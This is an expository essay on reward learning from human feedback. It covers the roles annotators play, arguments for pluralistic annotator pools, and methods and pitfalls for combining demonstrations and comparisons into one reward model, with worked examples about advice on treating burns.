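A demonstration written to company guidelines is evidence of how the annotator understood those guidelines. That is enough for a developer who wants annotators only to apply its policy. A burns nurse who writes without guidelines may also give evidence about how to treat burns. Demonstrations work oddly as votes, however, because supervised fine-tuning copies the mix of answers that annotators write. This is like picking an annotator at random for each user and letting her decide the answer. That might be a fair way to decide tone, but some users who ask about burns would get an annotator who wrongly believes in treating them with butter.

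A comparison is closer to a vote because many people can choose between the same two answers and the developer can count the choices. It becomes a vote only if a representative group takes part and the designers accept the result. Most pairs in InstructGPT's data had a single annotator, so the developer couldn't count choices across people. Developers also decide which answers annotators can choose between.

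The annotators' role also affects how we should judge strong optimisation, which can turn a 55–45 preference for one kind of answer into a model that gives it nearly every time. That model no longer reflects the minority's views, which is a failure if the comparisons were evidence about what the community thinks, but an ordinary result of majority rule if they were votes.

Evaluator judgements fit the evidence role best, since a judgement can be right or wrong. But judging whether an answer meets a standard is separate from choosing the standard. Coyne treats DeepMind's rule-based judgements for Sparrow as evidence about an objective matter. Because DeepMind wrote the rules, the judgements also apply its policy.

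A reward model's scores can't count as votes. In the authority role, a choice counts because of who made it, and even a perfectly accurate score only predicts a choice that nobody made. This doesn't matter for extension, where designers only need something that applies their judgement correctly. When the scores are used as evidence, their value depends on how accurately they measure what people want.

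One could object that a representative group might approve a set of principles and authorise a model to apply them, just as officials apply laws to cases that no legislator considered. Coyne describes a version of this, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside body chooses the principles. Annotators who compare answers one pair at a time have not given this kind of approval.

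### The case for pluralism

Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that developers should use more diverse annotators for epistemic and ethical reasons. The epistemic reason is that people in different social positions notice different things, and comparing their views can expose assumptions that everyone in one group shares. In primatology, for example, researchers concentrated on how male animals shaped social hierarchies until more women entered the field. The ethical reason is that a model trained by a uniform group can pass that group's biases on to everyone else.

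They consider the objection that letting moral and political values into the process would make its results less objective. Their reply draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that values are unavoidable when people decide whether to accept a claim, because being wrong has consequences. An annotator who isn't sure whether a burn remedy is dangerous has to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger. Douglas thinks objectivity can come from open discussion among diverse people. This is a good answer for decisions under uncertainty, but it doesn't mean that anyone's values should affect the answer to whether butter heals burns.

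Barman and colleagues would still exclude racist and sexist values from the instructions, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a possible framework. They also accept that diversity may conflict with expertise. They cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, and ask whether a more diverse user base might affect such results. Those figures don't show a link between the fall and user feedback. The conflict is still plausible, since a hundred random people may know less about burns than five nurses.

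Under one set of proposals, developers would be open about whose perspectives annotators represent, and pluralistic panels would write the instructions. Annotators with different views would discuss and revise their judgements, and reward models would preserve disagreement, perhaps giving more weight to relevant expertise. How well these proposals work depends on the annotators' role. Weighting by expertise should improve factual verdicts, but it would give some people extra votes if the annotators had authority. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but it also makes annotators' errors less independent.

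The right mix of annotators also depends on their role. According to Coyne, learning about a wide range of harms requires a diverse group, even if some members belong to very small minorities. Measuring a community's views normally requires a sample whose makeup matches the population's. When annotators are applying the designers' policy, a lack of diversity is a problem only if it makes them worse at predicting the designers' judgement.

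### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences, however representative, are the wrong target for AI systems that assist people across many parts of life. People's preferences change, depend on context and may not rank every pair of options. They also derive from values and social norms, which may matter more. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most truthfully say yes. Their answers measure enjoyment, not whether the chatbot should generate the stories. A fair process might give copyright holders a veto.

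On this view, the preferences developers collect are information about what people care about, and the proper target is a standard suited to the system's role. For a chatbot, that standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly in this way. An annotator who picks the more helpful answer is usually judging how good it is as an answer of its kind, not reporting what she would like to receive as a user. Her choices help the model learn an approximation of the standard.

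The ideal of a good assistant rules out the butter answer, but either A or B could be right, depending on the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people willingly trade one value against another, such as planning a trip or choosing between a correct answer and a shorter one. The burn question is probably one of these tasks once the dangerous answers are removed.

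Another reply is that people also disagree about what makes a good assistant, so somebody has to decide whose standard applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that stakeholders agree on it, which raises the questions about representation and authority again. People would then vote on the standards for judging answers rather than on the answers themselves. This could make the votes more considered, but it wouldn't guarantee agreement.

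*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with AI systems helps form people's preferences. If a system aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, its success doesn't show whether it respects their choices or has changed what they want. This matters more for feedback from people who use the same chatbot every day than for one answer about a burn, because people who are often flattered may come to expect it. A developer could compare the choices of new users with those of people who have used the chatbot for a year, but any difference would be hard to interpret because the people who stayed may have liked flattery from the beginning.

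## Learning from several kinds of input at once

A developer who has both demonstrations and comparisons can use them in separate stages, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or infer a single reward function from both. Combining them requires an assumption about how their errors are related, and a wrong assumption can result in very high confidence in a false conclusion.

### Multiplying the evidence

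The standard method, which Jeon and colleagues describe, uses the Boltzmann choice model to calculate how probable each input is under a candidate reward function, then multiplies the results:

$$P(r \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) \propto P(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r,\, \mathcal{C}_i,\, \beta_i)$$

Each input c_i has its own option set and beta. Suppose an annotator writes the detailed answer about burns, A, and later chooses it over the short answer, B. With the rewards from the earlier burn example, she is about 11 times as likely to write A if she wants detail as if she wants brevity, and about 6 times as likely to choose it over B. Together, the two inputs give odds of about 68 to 1, so a learner that started with even odds assigns a 98.6% probability to her wanting detail.

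The multiplication is valid only if the inputs are independent given the reward. If we already knew what she wanted, learning what she wrote would not help us predict what she chooses. Her two acts can agree, but only because both reflect what she wants.

### When inputs share a cause

Guidelines for annotators are one such reason. Suppose there is an even chance that her guidelines included an instruction to favour thorough answers, and the learner has no access to them. With that instruction, she writes and chooses A whether she wants detail or brevity. Without it, she favours A 80% of the time if she wants detail and 20% of the time if she wants brevity. Averaged over the two possibilities, she favours A 90% of the time if she wants detail and 60% if she wants brevity.

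Those averages are correct for any single input. If she writes A, the probability that she wants detail rises from 50% to 60%. The error appears when she also chooses A and the learner multiplies:

| Inputs, all favouring A | Learner's probability that she wants detail | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 61% |
| 5 | 88% | 57% |
| 10 | 98% | 53% |

The correct probability eventually falls because someone who wanted detail, and had no guideline about it, would sometimes have favoured B. Ten inputs in a row for A therefore suggest that she was following a rule, but the learner treats each one as new evidence of what she wants. A developer who checked the demonstrations and comparisons separately would find nothing wrong with the assumed rates.

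An annotator's beliefs can have the same effect. If she thinks butter heals burns, she may write the butter answer, C, and also choose it over B. Her demonstration and her comparison then seem to confirm each other, but both come from one mistake. Collecting the two from different people would help with beliefs that only she holds, but not with guidelines that everyone follows. The developer would have to vary those guidelines between groups.

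A learner can account for a shared cause, such as the guidelines or the annotator's habits, by treating it as another unknown, as in the correct column of the table. To see whether this is necessary, a developer could check whether annotators who write longer answers than the fitted model predicts also choose longer answers more often than it predicts. If the inputs were independent given the reward, there would be no such link.

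### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without using the games' scores as rewards. The agents first imitated an expert's play, then learned a reward from choices between short clips. In seven of the nine games, they did better than agents that only imitated. A person supplied the demonstrations, but in most runs a program with access to the score chose between the clips.

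Jeon and colleagues tested whether a learner would arrive at this order by itself. At each step, it could request a demonstration or a comparison, and it picked whichever it estimated would rule out more candidate rewards. The tasks were routes across grids of coloured tiles, with four grids for learning and four for testing, and a simulated person gave flawless answers. Demonstrations were most useful at first but soon added little, and comparisons were then better for fine adjustments. Learning from both gave better routes on the test grids than demonstrations alone, and took fewer requests than comparisons alone. However, the selection rule favoured demonstrations, because it scored demonstrations by their average result and comparisons by their worst.

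A more general version of the rule measures how much information each request is expected to provide. In the burn example, one bit would settle whether the annotator wants detail or brevity. Starting from even odds, asking her for a demonstration provides 0.41 bits on average, and asking her to compare A with B provides 0.30. But if writing takes five minutes and choosing takes one, the comparison provides more than three times as much information per minute. Jeon and colleagues note that a learner can easily account for such differences between requests.

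The estimate for the demonstration also depends on what she could have written. If she could not have written A, her demonstration provides only 0.13 bits. A learner that wrongly counts A among her options will overestimate how informative demonstrations are and keep requesting them.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2022) used the same order with robots in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*. Their learner first estimated the reward from demonstrations, then chose comparisons to refine the estimate, trying to pick ones that people could answer easily. The method did better than the alternatives both in simulation and when people taught a robot with an arm. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) identifies two limits of this method. The reward has to be a weighted sum of features that researchers have carefully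 selected, and the learner has to generate new comparisons as it goes, which is expensive in practice.

The choice of question can matter as much as the kind of input. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* includes a grid world with lava, where a simulated teacher could compare routes or stop the agent in an emergency. When the questions were random, emergency stops taught the agent more than comparisons did. Touching lava had the largest effect on the reward, but two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it, while stops tended to happen just before the agent entered it. When the teacher selected informative grids and questions, every kind of feedback led to nearly perfect behaviour. However, the teacher selected them using the true reward, which a real learner doesn't know.

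If people can choose which kind of input to give, their choice is further evidence of what they want. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it. Suppose an annotator can pick the butter answer, pick the toothpaste answer, or write her own. If she writes her own, she indicates that neither is good enough, which an ordinary comparison can't record.

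### A separate beta for each input

People may be more consistent at choosing answers than at writing them, or the reverse, and the learner has to decide how much to trust each act. Consider again the annotator who writes B but later chooses A over B. The table keeps beta at 1 for her comparison and changes only the beta for her demonstration:

| Beta for the demonstration | Probability that she wants detail |
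|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 3 | 37% |

With a beta of 3, her single demonstration outweighs her comparison.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested this choice in simulations and with real people in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. They found that overestimating people's consistency could make the inferred reward much less accurate. Fitting beta to data for each type of feedback gave better results than using a default value, even when people's errors were systematic instead of random. When people performed the task very badly, the learner learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations, even with the same beta for both.

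To measure beta directly, researchers need a task with a known reward, such as a game with points. No such reward exists for the choice between A and B, and an annotator's consistency in a game may differ from her consistency with medical advice. But if she both writes and compares answers to the same prompts, a learner can estimate the ratio between her beta for writing and her beta for choosing. Suppose she writes A twice as often as B and chooses A four times as often as B. The log odds are twice as large for choosing, so her beta for writing is half her beta for choosing, provided that the model of her options is right and she has no habit of favouring either answer.

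If one person usually writes B but usually chooses A, no two positive betas can explain both behaviours with a single reward function, because that function must rank one answer above the other. Either she had different options when writing, or something besides reward affected what she wrote or chose.

### Larger mixtures of feedback

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten tasks with robots and cars. The six were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They trained a reward model on each kind and averaged the models' scores. The average matched the best single kind in a task with a running robot, but with a walking robot it did no better than a typical single kind and sometimes worse. Early tests suggested that combining a few selected kinds worked better than combining all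 six.

A plain average gives a poor reward model as much influence as a good one. Metz and colleagues therefore tried giving less weight to uncertain models, but this also failed in some cases, perhaps because the uncertainty estimates were poor. The types of feedback weren't fully independent, since the demonstrations reused expert runs that the researchers had generated as corrections. Reward models trained on these two types of feedback matched the true reward least well, although some still led to good policies.

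Brown and colleagues trained a single reward model on all the feedback together, rather than in stages, because a model that learns from demonstrations first may later forget what it learned only from them. In four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and crossing a grid beside a cliff, their method beat both training in stages and another method of combining the inputs. It also used rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information.

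They found that no mixture of feedback was best in every task. When they divided a similar total amount of feedback in different ways, demonstrations alone worked best in two tasks, and demonstrations with comparisons worked best in one. In the cliff task, the best mixture also included examples of bad behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) applied joint training to a chatbot. Their method alternates between updating the reward model on demonstrations and comparisons, each with an adjustable weight, and training the policy against the updated reward. If the weight on demonstrations is zero, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF. They report that using both inputs can make training less sensitive to having much more data of one kind than the other.

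On RewardBench, whose limits an earlier section described, joint training scored 72.6% and comparisons alone scored 71.2%. The improvement came from questions about reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. In the other three categories, the scores differed by about a point or less. The demonstrations may therefore have taught the reward model to recognise sound reasoning without changing much else.

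None of the feedback in these three studies came directly from people. Metz and colleagues and Brown and colleagues generated it from known rewards, while Zeng and colleagues used dialogues and preference labels from language models. The studies show that the methods can combine information when the feedback roughly fits the methods' assumptions. They can't show how well the methods work with feedback from an annotator who is tired, follows a guideline or can recognise an answer she could not write.

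### Turning every input into a pair

All three studies turned demonstrations into comparisons. Metz and colleagues ranked each demonstration above random behaviour, while Brown and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues ranked it above the learner's own behaviour.

There are strong practical reasons to turn demonstrations into pairs. The choice formula for a demonstration sums over everything the person could have done, and no computer can score every possible answer to a question about burns. A pair requires only two scores. Corrections are also easy to turn into pairs, with the corrected answer preferred to the original, so a developer can train one reward model on all the data with the loss that already works for comparisons.

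Zeng and colleagues also make a mathematical case, showing that comparing demonstrations with the policy's own answers can approximate the full formula, because a sample of the policy's answers replaces the sum. Suppose annotators write answer B 80% of the time and answer A 20%, while the policy does the reverse. If we pair demonstrations with policy answers at random, B beats A in 64% of pairs and A beats B in 4%. The rest contain the same answer twice. Training on these pairs moves the policy towards B. Once the policy also gives B 80% of the time, each answer beats the other equally often.

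The false labels therefore cancel out once the policy matches the annotators. But the result is still a form of imitation, because B scores higher only while annotators write it more often than the policy does. 80% of the same annotators might choose A if they saw both answers.

Nobody compared the demonstration with the model's answer, and the assumption that the demonstration is better becomes less reliable as the model improves. Zeng and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable if the demonstrations are of high quality. They tested two methods that rely on it, starting from a model that scored 5.37 on a test of conversation. One method raised the score to 6.33 in its first round and 6.60 in its second. The other, SPIN, raised it to 6.16 in its first round, but the score fell to 3.29 in its second. The fall may have had other causes, such as unstable training. Still, a developer could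 check the assumption before each round by having people compare a sample of the pairs.

Brown and colleagues' method normally follows a similar rule, ranking examples of bad behaviour below everything the learner does. They left that ranking out in the cliff task because the learner could easily do as badly as the bad examples.

Metz and colleagues paired demonstrations with random behaviour, which makes false labels much rarer. In their tasks, this worked better than pairing demonstrations with mediocre behaviour. However, a chatbot might learn very little from such pairs. Any answer about treating burns is better than a string of random words, so the comparison gives the chatbot no reason to recommend water over butter.

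Other inputs also lose information when they become pairs. Ratings of 2 and 1 produce the same pair as ratings of 7 and 6. A correction that replaced only "butter" becomes a preference for one whole answer over another. If an annotator marks C as harmful and the dataset records only that B beats C, a burns specialist reading the data can't tell that anyone made a medical claim. Developers can limit this loss by keeping the original inputs and recording where each pair came from. They could then fit a separate beta for each source, or remove a source that turns out to be misleading.

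Converting demonstrations into comparisons can also make compatible acts look contradictory. Suppose an annotator writes B, the policy produces A, and she later chooses A over B. Conversion treats her demonstration as preferred to the policy's output, so the data contains one pair in which B wins and one in which A wins, even if she wrote B only because she couldn't write A.

### Writing short answers and choosing long ones

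Suppose that throughout a dataset, annotators write something like B on 80% of prompts, but choose the answer like A 80% of the time when they see both kinds. If the learner treats both acts as choices between A and B, with equal weight and the same beta, the best-fitting single reward scores the two answers equally. It predicts that annotators will write and choose each answer half the time, which is wrong in both cases.

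The developer should first check that the same people wrote and compared answers to the same prompts. In InstructGPT's data, customers' prompts were much more common among the comparisons than among the demonstrations, and customers might have asked questions that needed longer answers.

If the conflict remains when the people and prompts are the same, there are at least four explanations, and each predicts a different result when the developer changes the task:

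| Explanation | Change to the task | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a long answer takes too much effort | Pay by the hour and let annotators dictate | Their answers become longer |
| They lack the knowledge or skill to write A | Provide a medical reference and a sample outline, with no extra time | They add the missing advice |
| They mistake length for quality | Offer B beside a padded version of B with no new advice | They choose the padded version |
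| They want detail as readers but prefer to be brief as writers | Offer to expand their answers accurately at no cost to them | They decline, but still choose A when reading |

Several explanations may be true at once, so the size of each change matters as well as its direction. If dictation closes half the gap in length and a medical reference closes most of the rest, effort and skill explain nearly all of the conflict. The padded answer is especially useful because neither effort nor skill would explain why annotators chose it. But if they choose A over a version of B padded to the same length, the extra advice must be part of the reason.

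The right training depends on which explanation is true. If effort or skill kept the demonstrations short, the developer can still learn from the advice in them but should rely on comparisons to decide how much detail to give. If annotators mistake length for quality, the demonstrations may be the better guide to length, and the developer should collect comparisons between answers of similar length. If people want different things as writers and as readers, the comparisons are more relevant to a chatbot, because its users read the answers. Treating A and B as equally good, as the combined reward did, would be a mistake in every case except the one where annotators mistake length for quality, and there it would be right only by accident.
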